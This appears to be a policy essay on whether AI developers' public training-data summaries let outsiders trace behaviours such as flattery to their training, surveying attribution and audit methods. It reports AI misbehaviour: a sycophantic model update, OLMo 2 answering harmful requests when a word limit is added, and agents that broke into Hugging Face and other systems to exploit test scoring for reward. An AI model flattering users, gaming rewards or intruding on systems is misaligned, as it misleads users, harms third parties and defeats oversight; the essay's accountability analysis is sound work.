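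The best summaries come from developers of open models, but publishing a model's weights does not guarantee a good summary. DeepSeek received lower grades than OpenAI, and Google received the same grades for an open model as for a closed one. The best-graded developers seem to share a commitment to openness about data as well as weights. No graded summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI received more than a C+ on either measure, and all six of OpenAI's received the same pair of grades.

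The tracker also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the researchers could not find one. Just over half are from Google (14), Anthropic (6) and OpenAI (4). The list includes Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

At first glance, coverage hardly improved after enforcement began. The researchers had found summaries for about 66% of the models on their lists in August and 63% in December. However, these percentages are rough, for several reasons:

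- New models kept appearing, so providers could publish many more summaries and still fall behind.
- The 80 summaries include some for old Microsoft models, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, that are not due until August 2027.
- A missing summary is not always a breach. OpenAI has published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Accountability Lab accepts that one document might legally cover both if Sol was built from Luna, which outsiders do not know.
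- The lists are incomplete. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, appear on neither.

The clearest change is among the leading closed models. In January nobody could find a training data summary for any of them, but by December most had one.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as Saturday 29 August. That may be when the requests became widely known, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wrote about them on LinkedIn that weekend. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

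One set of requests concerned the safety and security of models, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computer systems that summer. The other concerned transparency and copyright. According to Mondaq, it went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Office told them to provide summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law.

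Other reports are less specific about which companies received which requests. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies about the two subjects, but would not name them. MLex adds that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. If Mondaq's account is right, the copyright requests probably did not target companies that had published summaries, such as OpenAI, even if those summaries were vague.

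A request for information comes before any formal investigation and does not mean that a company has broken the law. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to the news site Arab 48. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. In early December the AI Accountability Lab said the Office was still investigating compliance with the rules on summaries.

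The Commission is also considering changes to copyright law and asked for views on a list of options until 3 November. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) describes the options, which include duties to disclose web crawlers, keep records and submit to independent audits. Another would have courts presume in some cases that a developer had used protected content unless it could show otherwise. The Commission has not said which it prefers.

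### California's version

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which the state passed in 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets, covering twelve points:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose;
3. the number of data points, which can be a general range;
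4. the types of data points;
5. whether any of the data is protected by copyright, trademark or patent;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate information about consumers;
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why;
10. when the data was collected;
11. when the developer first used the datasets;
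12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

California's law covers post-training data too, because its definition of training includes fine-tuning. It goes further than the EU template by requiring developers to explain what their datasets are for and when they first used them, which could help an outsider guess which stage of training the datasets belonged to. But it has no equivalent of the EU's list of websites and sets no penalty of its own.

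California's law applies to systems released since the start of 2022, so it has covered GPT-4o since January 2026. The EU deadline for that model is not until August 2027.

On 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, xAI sued to block it. The company argued that its choice of datasets is a trade secret, and that forcing it to publish details would take its property without compensation. It also argued that the law violates its right to free speech and is too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, so developers still had to follow it. The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. In the EU, where the Commission's template includes protection for trade secrets, xAI has published summaries for Grok 4.5 and for a voice model.

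## Could anyone trace a behaviour with the published summaries?

Suppose the café assistant runs on GPT-6 Astra and began flattering people after an update to that model. An outsider looking for the cause could start with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a seven-page document dated 2 September, the day before the model's release in the EU. It would give them a few leads, but no way to tell which part of the training caused the flattery.

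### What each entry is worth to an investigator

| Entry | OpenAI's answer | Use in investigating the flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models it builds on | None | Rules out flattery carried over in an older model's parameters |
| Amount of data | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video | None |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | Little, because OpenAI does not say which parts it kept |
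| Licensed data | "Broad partnerships" that may include access to archives | None |
| Other private data | Data from third parties on "a diverse set of domains and contexts" | None |
| Scraped websites | Kinds of site, such as research repositories, government resources and community sites | Little, because OpenAI names no sites |
| User data | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Makes users' conversations a possible cause |
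| Synthetic data | Text and other media from GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed models | Gives the outsider three named model generations to test for the same flattery |
| Other data | Material that OpenAI and its vendors created, some of it with experienced professionals | Makes example answers a possible cause |

OpenAI never mentions reinforcement learning, preference data or rewards in this document. It writes that models "may" generate examples for instruction following, among other purposes, but it doesn't name or give the size of any instruction, preference or reinforcement-learning dataset. The outsider's two main suspected causes are a reward for user approval and a set of flattering example answers, which are the parts of training the document covers least.

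Some of the answers are also hard to interpret. The Commission's form has only "Yes" and "No" boxes for licensed data, and OpenAI added a third, "Other". On user data, it ticked "No" for interactions with Astra and "Yes" for OpenAI's other products. These answers are consistent if OpenAI means that the public had not yet used Astra, while ChatGPT users had been talking to older models. The "Yes" shows that some user data went into the training, but not how much, or whether thumbs-up ratings counted towards a reward.

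OpenAI's own web crawling ended in about May 2026, but it gives 6 August as the latest date for other data. Anything it collected in the last two months or so therefore probably came from other sources, such as users, vendors or other models. Because post-training comes last, this late data is a plausible source of the assistant's behaviour, although it could also have been a public dataset unrelated to the assistant's manner.

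### One summary for every later release

The outsider wants to know what changed between two releases of Astra. OpenAI says its disclosures about data types and quantities apply to Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The release that responded with a question about the café's losses and the one that responded with praise for the plan would therefore share one summary, so the outsider could not use it to see how their training data differed.

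OpenAI does not define the lifecycle, so a reader can't tell whether it includes a later model such as GPT-6.1 Sol. The European Commission lets a provider use one summary for several versions only if the content would be identical for each, and asks the provider to list the versions. OpenAI lists only "GPT-6 Astra".

OpenAI also made this statement before the later releases existed. If it trains one of them on people's conversations with Astra, its "No" on interactions with the model could become false. The Commission's rules would then call for an updated summary, but the update might not be due for six months.

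### Comparing three of OpenAI's summaries

An outsider might learn more by comparing models. OpenAI has also published *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026). The table lists every substantive difference between the three documents, apart from the models' names.

| Entry | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
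| Release in the EU | 11 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Date of the summary | 30 July 2026 | 29 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| Video | 10,000 to 1 million hours | More than 1 million hours | More than 1 million hours |
| Latest data | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 August 2026 |
| Period of web crawling | 2018 to August 2025 | 2018 to December 2025 | March 2013 to May 2026 |
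| Named sources of synthetic data | GPT-5, the o-series and the GPT-4 family | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 |

OpenAI reused the rest almost word for word, including the sentence about experienced professionals and the list of kinds of website. Other things about the data probably changed over three models, and OpenAI seems to have written descriptions general enough to fit all of them. It doesn't explain why the crawling for Astra began in 2013, before the company existed. The entry also covers crawling that others did on a provider's behalf, which might account for the early date.

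The goblins are a useful test of these summaries because OpenAI has published its own account of what caused them. In the GPT-5.5 summary, OpenAI names GPT-5.4 as a source of synthetic data. An outsider who knew about GPT-5.4's habit could have guessed that GPT-5.5 picked it up from text GPT-5.4 wrote. That guess fits the feedback loop in OpenAI's account.

The same outsider would have found no sign of the reward that started the goblins. OpenAI also dated the GPT-5.5 summary three months after the model's release, and by then it had already explained the goblins itself.

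### Anthropic's summary and an open model's

Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI about post-training and less about synthetic data. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training text and images. Anthropic adds that it may train on chats when users send feedback, for example with the thumbs buttons, and on data from its employees' use of internal models.

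If the café assistant ran on Claude Opus 5, the outsider would therefore know that the model's training used preference data and may have used feedback from users. This would make it more plausible that training rewarded approval, but it would not show whether a thumbs-up raised the reward or only gave Anthropic permission to use the chat.

Elsewhere Anthropic is vaguer than OpenAI. It lists kinds of site and the endings .com, .org and .net when asked for the most relevant domain names. It gives only types, such as "large language models", when asked which models generated its synthetic data. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) criticises Anthropic for not listing the models. Without their names, an outsider can't check whether those models also flatter people.

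The summary for Apertus 1.5, the newer version of the open Swiss model, is much more detailed. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives the amount of text as 17 trillion tokens instead of only ticking a range. It names 18 large datasets, six each for text, audio and images, and links to a complete list of the pretraining datasets. The developers also answer "No" to the questions about user data, licensed data and other private data. If Apertus flattered people, an outsider could therefore rule out ratings from its own users as the cause.

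But even this summary has little on post-training. It covers two models that were only pretrained and two that can follow instructions, without separating out the data used to train the models to follow instructions. For post-training data, the developers link to a repository with the code for version 1 and promise the code for 1.5 soon. They don't name the models that generated their synthetic data. They also don't describe the crawlers they report using, an omission that AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* points out too.

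An outsider could still try to trace a behaviour in Apertus, because the Swiss AI Initiative has released the model's datasets, training code, weights and intermediate checkpoints, which most attribution methods need. The summary would help the outsider find some of these, but the analysis would use the released files.

A high grade for a summary is weak evidence of its value for attribution. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus* (2026) assesses the summary for the original model, which had the best scores in the first study. Among its suggested improvements, the lab notes that the developers didn't strictly need to mention, in the field on types of content, that the training data is fully transparent and reproducible. The lab's point is fair, since it was checking whether each answer matched its question, but for someone trying to trace a behaviour, the developers' statement is the most important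 one in the document.

### What an outsider can do with a summary

An outsider can use a summary to rule out a source if the developer says it did not use it. In Astra's summary, OpenAI gives a plain "No" to only one of the questions about sources, the one about interactions with the model itself. OpenAI also states that Astra is not a fine-tune of an earlier model, so any flattery that came from an older model must have come through data rather than inherited parameters.

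Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that nobody audits the answers, so these exclusions depend on trust. Maynard also collected published summaries into a dataset and found that the size ranges reveal little. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, is in the same top range for text as the largest commercial models.

The names of the models that generated synthetic data are more useful, because an outsider can test those models. In the café case, the outsider could send the same doubtful business plans to Astra and to the three model generations that OpenAI names. If GPT-5.5 flattered people and the other two did not, the outsider might suspect that Astra had learned the habit from GPT-5.5's answers.

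There are three problems with this inference:

- OpenAI could have trained both models with the same kind of reward or the same raters, in which case they would share a habit even if neither learned it from the other. An odd habit, such as mentioning goblins, is better evidence of copying than flattery, which many assistants have.
- The list is incomplete. OpenAI writes that the sources "include" these models, and that it also used specialised models of its own and of other companies, which it does not name.
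- The flattery began with an update. If OpenAI used the same synthetic data before and after the update, that data can't explain the change by itself.

Tracing the data further back is difficult. The Commission asks providers to link to the summaries of the models that generated their data, where those summaries exist, but OpenAI gives no links. By December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found no summary for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Terra, and for GPT-5.4 it had found only the summary of a smaller version, GPT-5.4 Nano.

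A summary can also help an outsider choose the data for a fine-tuning probe. The outsider could use several thousand of GPT-5.5's answers to ordinary requests as the suspect data, and answers from a more candid model as the control. Without OpenAI's summary, the outsider would have to guess which models to collect answers from.

The other entries add less, because anyone would expect a modern chatbot to have learned from web pages, conversations and paid experts. The outsider's earlier calculation gave a ratio of 5 to 3 in favour of a reward for approval over a flattering instruction set. OpenAI could have written the same summary in either case, so it doesn't change the ratio.

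### Were the summaries meant for this?

The summaries were never designed for tracing a model's behaviour, so it may seem unfair to judge them by that standard. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the rule as serving transparency and the exercise of rights. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained its model on her books doesn't need to know how they changed the model's behaviour.

The Commission calls its template a "common minimal baseline" and lets providers voluntarily disclose more. The summaries can't be used to trace flattery, but that isn't a fault given the rule's aims.

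This defence works better for the template than for what companies have written in it. A novelist who reads that OpenAI crawled "document-hosting and sharing services" still doesn't know whether it took her books, so the entry doesn't help the people it was mainly meant for. The summaries were also supposed to help researchers, who may reasonably complain that they can't evaluate a model's risks when three models have almost the same description.

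Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why the developer chose that data or how anyone could challenge the choice. Orr argues that a list of contents therefore does not make the developer accountable, because the reasons behind the choice determine whose interests the developer protects and who is harmed when something goes wrong.

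More detailed lists might not solve this problem. Developers build datasets through a series of improvised decisions, and according to Orr, documentation written afterwards turns these into a tidy story that hides where they could have decided differently. For example, outsiders don't know how AI companies' crawlers find and prioritise new pages, and research has found that such choices can favour older, well-linked sites run by English-language institutions.

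The flattering version of GPT-4o supports Orr's argument. A list of its training content would not have shown that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' ratings, or that it released the update despite its testers' doubts. The café owner would need records of decisions like these to learn whether the company chose to make its assistant flatter her.

But knowing why a developer made a change is different from knowing what the change did. If OpenAI had published its reasons for adding the reward at the time, an outsider would have known which change to suspect first, but would still have needed to measure the flattery with and without that change to find out whether the suspicion was right.

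### Would perfect compliance change the result?

Companies could follow the template much more closely than they do. If OpenAI fully completed every field, Astra's summary would gain a list of the top 10% of domain names, an explanation of how the company chose material from Common Crawl, and links to the summaries of the models that generated Astra's data. OpenAI would also have to describe any data that people labelled or produced for reinforcement learning, including any human ratings it had paid for.

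Authors and publishers would gain most from the domain names. An outsider studying flattery would also gain something, because the list might include sites full of gushing reviews, whose text would be a natural choice for a probe. But tracing a behaviour would still be impossible, even if every provider complied. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* treats enforcing a disclosure rule and achieving its intended outcome as separate problems.

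One reason is that the template puts most emphasis on large datasets, while a very small one can change how an assistant behaves. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code. If each had 500 tokens, which is only a guess, the set would total 3 million tokens, less than a three-millionth of the text that OpenAI reports for Astra. For a model trained on 5 trillion tokens of public text, the template's 3% threshold for naming a public dataset would be 150 billion tokens, or 50,000 times the estimated size of the insecure code set.

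The precise figures Open Future wanted would have made a new batch of ratings easier to notice, but would not have shown how the ratings affected the model.

Another limitation is that the template covers the content of the training data, while the cause of a behaviour may lie in how the developer used that data. Suppose the café company had always trained on its users' conversations, and in the update began rewarding the kinds of reply that users had given a thumbs-up. Even a perfect summary would list the same product under user data before and after the update, and the template has no field for a reward function or its weight. The outsider could have two accurate and complete summaries that differ only in their dates, one for the assistant that asked about the café's losses and one for the assistant that called the plan bold.

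## What disclosure or access would make outside attribution possible?

Zhang and colleagues assume that outsiders have the training data, partly because they expect laws such as the AI Act to make it more transparent. The published summaries fall far short of providing that data, so someone investigating the café assistant's flattery would need more. The table lists six things a developer could offer, starting with the one that reveals least.

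| Disclosure or access | What an outsider could do with it | Finest level of attribution |
|---|---|---|
| A log of post-training changes for each release | Draw up a list of suspects | None |
| Names, sizes and samples of post-training datasets | Run fine-tuning probes on the developer's own kind of data | None |
| Old versions kept available | Repeat and extend version comparisons | Training stage, if the versions include checkpoints from between stages |
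| Published results of training with a dataset removed | See how much the dataset contributed | Dataset, for behaviours the developer measured |
| Attribution run by the developer on an outsider's query | Get a ranking of examples for a particular reply | Single example, if the outsider trusts the developer |
| Supervised access to data, checkpoints and gradients | Run attribution methods and, with enough computing power, check them by retraining | Single example, dataset or training stage |

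### What each option would add

Outsiders learned only on 2 May that OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o had added a reward based on users' ratings. If OpenAI had published a change log with the update, they would have known on the first day. A log could also shift the 5 to 3 ratio in the café case between a reward for approval and a flattering instruction set. If the company had added the reward in the update and left the instruction set alone, the reward would be much more likely to be the cause of a change that began with the update. If it had changed both, the ratio would stay about the same. The log would help here only if it covered rewards and their weights as well as data.

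If a company disclosed the names and sizes of its post-training datasets, along with random samples from them, an outsider could run a fine-tuning probe on the company's own examples instead of imitations. The samples would have to be large to include rare examples. If one example in a thousand praises a bad idea, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample of 3,000 still has a 5% chance.

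Results in *Watch the Weights* (2025) suggest that the size of a dataset is a poor guide to its effect. The paper compares the topics in OLMo's published post-training data with the directions in which fine-tuning changed the model. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the sampled examples but matched none of the directions the method found. Content about Midjourney, an image generator, made up only about 0.1% and matched three. The 0.1% figure is rough because it represents only three examples in a sample of 3,000.

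If a developer kept old versions of a model available, outsiders could run new tests on them after they were replaced. Also offering checkpoints from between the stages of training would help more, because outsiders could see at which stage a behaviour such as flattery appeared. The developer could do this without releasing training data. Checkpoints from before safety training may answer dangerous requests, though, so a developer would probably restrict who could use them.

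Results from training a model without a particular dataset would be the first causal evidence on the list, but they would cover only the behaviours the developer thought to measure. OpenAI, for example, had no pre-release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o. If the developer also let outsiders query the model trained without the dataset, they could test it for flattery, mentions of goblins or any other behaviour without seeing the data.

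A developer could also run attribution on a reply that an outsider sends in, and rank the training examples, or just the datasets, by their influence on it. Ilyas and Engstrom's exact method might be practical for a short fine-tuning stage. The outsider would have to trust the ranking unless the developer also removed the top-ranked examples, retrained the model and let the outsider query it.

Under supervised access, outsiders would do this work themselves on the developer's computers. They could use the reward functions as well as the data, but could not copy anything.

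### What OLMoTrace matches

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI has gone further than any of these options by releasing the weights, training data, code and checkpoints of its OLMo models to everyone. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the full training data for the words of a model's reply. For the largest OLMo 2 model, that data comprises 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, including the post-training data.

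The tool first finds every stretch of the reply that appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match. It keeps those with the rarest wording, about 23 for a typical reply, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how closely their wording matches the whole conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the tool uses an index that sorts every passage, much as a dictionary sorts words.

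A match shows only that the model could have learned a phrase from a document. Suppose OLMo's reply to the café owner included the phrase "a remarkable instinct for business" about her, and the tool found those words in a magazine profile. The model may have seen thousands of similar sentences, in which case it would have written the same thing without the profile. The profile also would not explain why the model praised a plan that was likely to lose money. Liu, Blanton and colleagues themselves warn users not to interpret the documents as having a causal effect on the reply.

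Word-for-word matching can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests OLMoTrace on code after renaming the variables and functions. The new names break long matches into short fragments that many documents share. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than another method at ranking the true source highly.

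Closed developers could offer a similar tool, since it needs only the training data and an ordinary server with a lot of storage. To avoid revealing documents, they could return just the names of the datasets that contain a match. This would help an author looking for copied sentences more than someone investigating a model's flattery.

### Tracing a harmful habit in OLMo 2

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used the released data and checkpoints to trace a behaviour that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 normally refused harmful requests, but it sometimes complied when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The checkpoint from before preference training almost never did this, but after preference training the model gave harmful answers to 7.63% of such requests. This suggests that the behaviour appeared during preference training.

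That stage used 378,341 pairs of answers, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri

1. collected 150 prompts that triggered the habit, each with a harmful answer from the later model and a harmless answer from the earlier one;
2. fed both answers to the earlier model, recorded its average internal activity for each, and subtracted one from the other;
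3. averaged the 150 differences to get a direction, $v$, that represents the habit;
4. calculated the same kind of difference, $v_d$, between the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair $d$;
5. ranked the pairs by how closely the two directions agreed:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v \cdot v_d}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert v_d\rVert}$$

The score is close to 1 if training on the pair should push the model towards the habit, and close to −1 if it should push the model away from it. Xiao and Aranguri then removed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the whole preference-training stage. They did the same with the pairs that two other methods ranked highest, and with random pairs.

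| How they chose the pairs to remove | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |
| Gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
| Internal activity | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |
| A language model's rating of how toxic the answers were | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% |

Many of the top-ranked pairs were mislabelled. In these pairs, the user had asked for something harmful, and the answer marked as preferred complied while the rejected one refused. When Xiao and Aranguri swapped the labels on 30,000 pairs instead of removing the pairs, the rate fell to 1.66%, although the model got somewhat worse at maths.

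This is strong evidence that the pairs contributed to the habit, because removing them made it rarer and removing random pairs did not. Small differences between the methods are less meaningful, because removing random pairs gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, and the published margins of error cover variation between prompts but not between training runs.

The simplest method, in which a language model read only the answers and rated their toxicity, gave the best result when 3,000 pairs were removed. It needed neither weights nor gradients. For the café assistant, an outsider with the preference data could ask a language model to find pairs in which the more flattering answer was preferred. These pairs would be good candidates, but the outsider would still have to retrain the assistant without them to find out whether they caused the flattery.

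The investigation also pointed to how the Allen Institute had built the dataset. It had collected answers from 20 language models and used GPT-4o to score them, and the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one. Some of the 20 models supplied far more than their share of the suspect answers. Removing all the data from the four worst models, as ranked by internal activity, cut the rate to 2.33%. Someone who knew only which models had written the data would have had a useful starting point.

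Xiao and Aranguri studied one behaviour in one family of models, and have not tested their method on instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. They say that OLMo is the only recent, competitive open model with the data and checkpoints they needed. (The developers of Apertus, the Swiss model, release much of the same material.)

### When the data looks innocent

The mislabelled pairs were easy to recognise once somebody looked at them, but inspecting the training data would not reveal subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A teacher model with a trait such as a love of cats writes lists of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers picks up the trait. The effect depends on the two sharing a base model.

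Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They kept only answers made up of numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of them without including the instruction about the animal. They then asked the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

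The share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% after. Without the standard system prompt it had seen in training, the same student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers, so most of the effect depended on that prompt.

Nief and colleagues trained the student with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and the result also depended on the rank, which sets how many parameters LoRA adds. The 50.4% came from a rank of 32. The share was 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters instead.

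This is a serious problem for an outsider with a complete copy of the data. Suppose the café company had used an older, flattering model to write thousands of maths solutions to train its new assistant. The solutions might contain no praise, so neither a reader nor OLMoTrace would connect them to flattery. The best clue would be the name of the model that wrote them, and the best test would be to train the assistant without them. The outsider would also need the training settings because, depending on them, the same numbers could produce a strong preference for wolves or none.

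Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on traits reliably. A developer that trains all of its model's parameters may therefore face little risk from it. But Nief and colleagues also note that Cloud and colleagues reliably found it in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training procedure outsiders don't know.

### Checking that the disclosed data is the real data

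A developer could leave embarrassing data out of its disclosure. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way for an auditor to check for this, called proof of training data. The developer gives the auditor a training transcript containing the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) had already set out the idea of a transcript and warned that developers would probably refuse to provide one.

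One of their tests uses the fact that a model remembers recent training data unusually well. For a text $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the auditor calculates

$$M(d,W) = \text{average loss on held-out texts} - L(d,W)$$

where $L$ is the loss. If the developer really trained on a batch of texts just before saving a checkpoint, $M$ should jump for those texts at that checkpoint. Invented checkpoints don't show this pattern. The test also exposes a developer that splices two training runs together to hide what went into the second, because the later checkpoints will not remember the data from the first.

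A dishonest developer might instead look for a different dataset that would produce the same model. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues have the developer calculate the starting parameters and the order of the data from a digital fingerprint of the dataset. Changing a single character in the dataset would change the whole order. The developer has to do this from the start of training, so it could not give the same guarantee for a model it has already released.

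An auditor could run these checks on 1% of the data with about 1.3% of the computing used in the original training. For a training run that cost $100 million, that would be $1.3 million. But the checks cover only the data that the developer claims to have used, so they can't detect extra data it kept secret. To detect that data, the auditor has to retrain the model from one checkpoint to the next and see whether the result matches, allowing for small differences between computers.

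Retraining takes much more computing. In the main experiment, checkpoints divided the training of a version of GPT-2 into 18 segments, so repeating one took about 5.6% of the original computing. If the developer had hidden data in half of the segments, an auditor who repeated two at random would have a 76% chance of picking at least one that contained it. If the data was in only one segment, the chance would be 11%. Plotting how far the parameters moved in each segment can show the auditor where to look, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. The 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o misaligned could be an addition of that size.

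Repeating every segment of training would give the best assurance. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out, this amounts to training the model again, which rules it out for pretraining. Repetition is more realistic for a short post-training stage. Xiao and Aranguri repeated OLMo 2's preference training at least 24 times, once for each change they made to the data.

Reinforcement learning is harder to verify. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol does not apply to it, because the model generates data during training and the developer can't fix the order of that data in advance. An auditor could still inspect the reward function and repeat parts of the training, but couldn't rule out a false training history as reliably.

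### What regulators can see in confidence

The AI Act gives regulators access to more than the public summary. Under Article 53(1)(a), providers must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, with some exemptions for open models. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, including the training methods, the main design choices, how the provider obtained and selected the data, and what the model is designed to optimise for. A reward for user approval would seem to belong in this documentation, although the public template does not cover it.

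Article 91 lets the Commission demand this documentation and any further information it needs to assess whether a provider is complying with the Act. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if that information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks (those serious enough to affect the EU as a whole). It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Neither article mentions training datasets or checkpoints. The Commission could argue that it needs them as further information, but it would have to connect the request to compliance or systemic risk.

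These powers could let a regulator trace a behaviour as far as the training stage or dataset responsible for it. They would help the café owner less, because regulators must keep trade secrets confidential and have no duty to investigate why an assistant flattered her. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that developers' safety claims may soon be difficult to verify unless evaluators get deeper access than they have now, and that this could undermine the aims of the AI Act.

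### What METR saw at OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company. Their ability to help with attribution will depend on whether they can open training records and request new training runs. An investigation at OpenAI in August 2026 shows how much the terms of access matter.

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research to investigate. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of their report. The investigators state that OpenAI made no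 redactions important to their conclusions apart from those they note.

Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, which is much more than an outsider gets through an API. The transcripts let the investigators work out that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scoring system worked so they could trick it.

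The investigators did not examine how training had produced this behaviour. Their agreement with OpenAI covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt notes that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, before that period began.

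METR and Redwood also couldn't experiment on the main model involved. LessWrong commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* quote the full report as saying that the team could not query the model and that, according to OpenAI, the company's own researchers couldn't either. Some argue that OpenAI controlled the terms too much for the investigation to count as independent. METR and Redwood did not take payment, and OpenAI invited them back twice when the first two days' access proved too limited.

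OpenAI examined the training and found evidence that rewards may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their tools were missing or broken. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward for completing the task.

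This attribution to a training stage is plausible, but outsiders had no chance to check it, just as they had none with OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o. Greenblatt says that confirming the claims in OpenAI's report was beyond the scope of the investigation. Checking them would have required the training runs, the rewards and a model trained without the faulty rewards. METR now wants investigations of serious incidents to examine how an agent's motives arose from its training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

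### Secrets, privacy, security and cost

Developers compete partly on their post-training data and methods, which is a good reason not to publish whole datasets or detailed reward functions. It is a weaker reason not to let outsiders query a copy of the assistant trained without the user ratings. By comparing that copy with the standard assistant, outsiders would learn how the ratings change the model without seeing any of them. Competitors might learn something from the comparison too, but far less than from the data.

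Testing a model's inputs and outputs isn't enough to trace its behaviour to its training, because different training histories can produce the same outputs. Casper and colleagues recall that Google, when lobbying on a draft of the AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as this kind of testing. Whatever its merits for measuring performance, that claim fails for attribution. Cen and Alur argue more persuasively that access to the whole training process is often unnecessary, because an auditing procedure that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to each one. That is reasonable for routine audits, but attribution has to be tailored because it concerns the history of one particular model. It therefore makes sense to reserve the deepest access for serious cases.

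Privacy matters most for user data. To find the rated conversations that led the café assistant to flatter people, someone would have to read what customers had told it about their debts, health or marriages. A ranking of datasets would avoid this and would often be enough. If an investigator needs to read conversations, the developer could remove names and allow access only on its own premises, although the remaining details can sometimes identify people.

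Outside access also creates security risks. Someone could leak a checkpoint, or use what they learned about a model's faults to attack it. Xiao and Aranguri made public that adding a word limit to a harmful request sometimes gets OLMo 2 to comply, but they also showed developers how to reduce the problem. For closed models, Casper and colleagues propose combining restricted interfaces and secure research rooms with legal safeguards like those already applied to auditors in other industries. These measures would lower the risk of a leak but not remove it.

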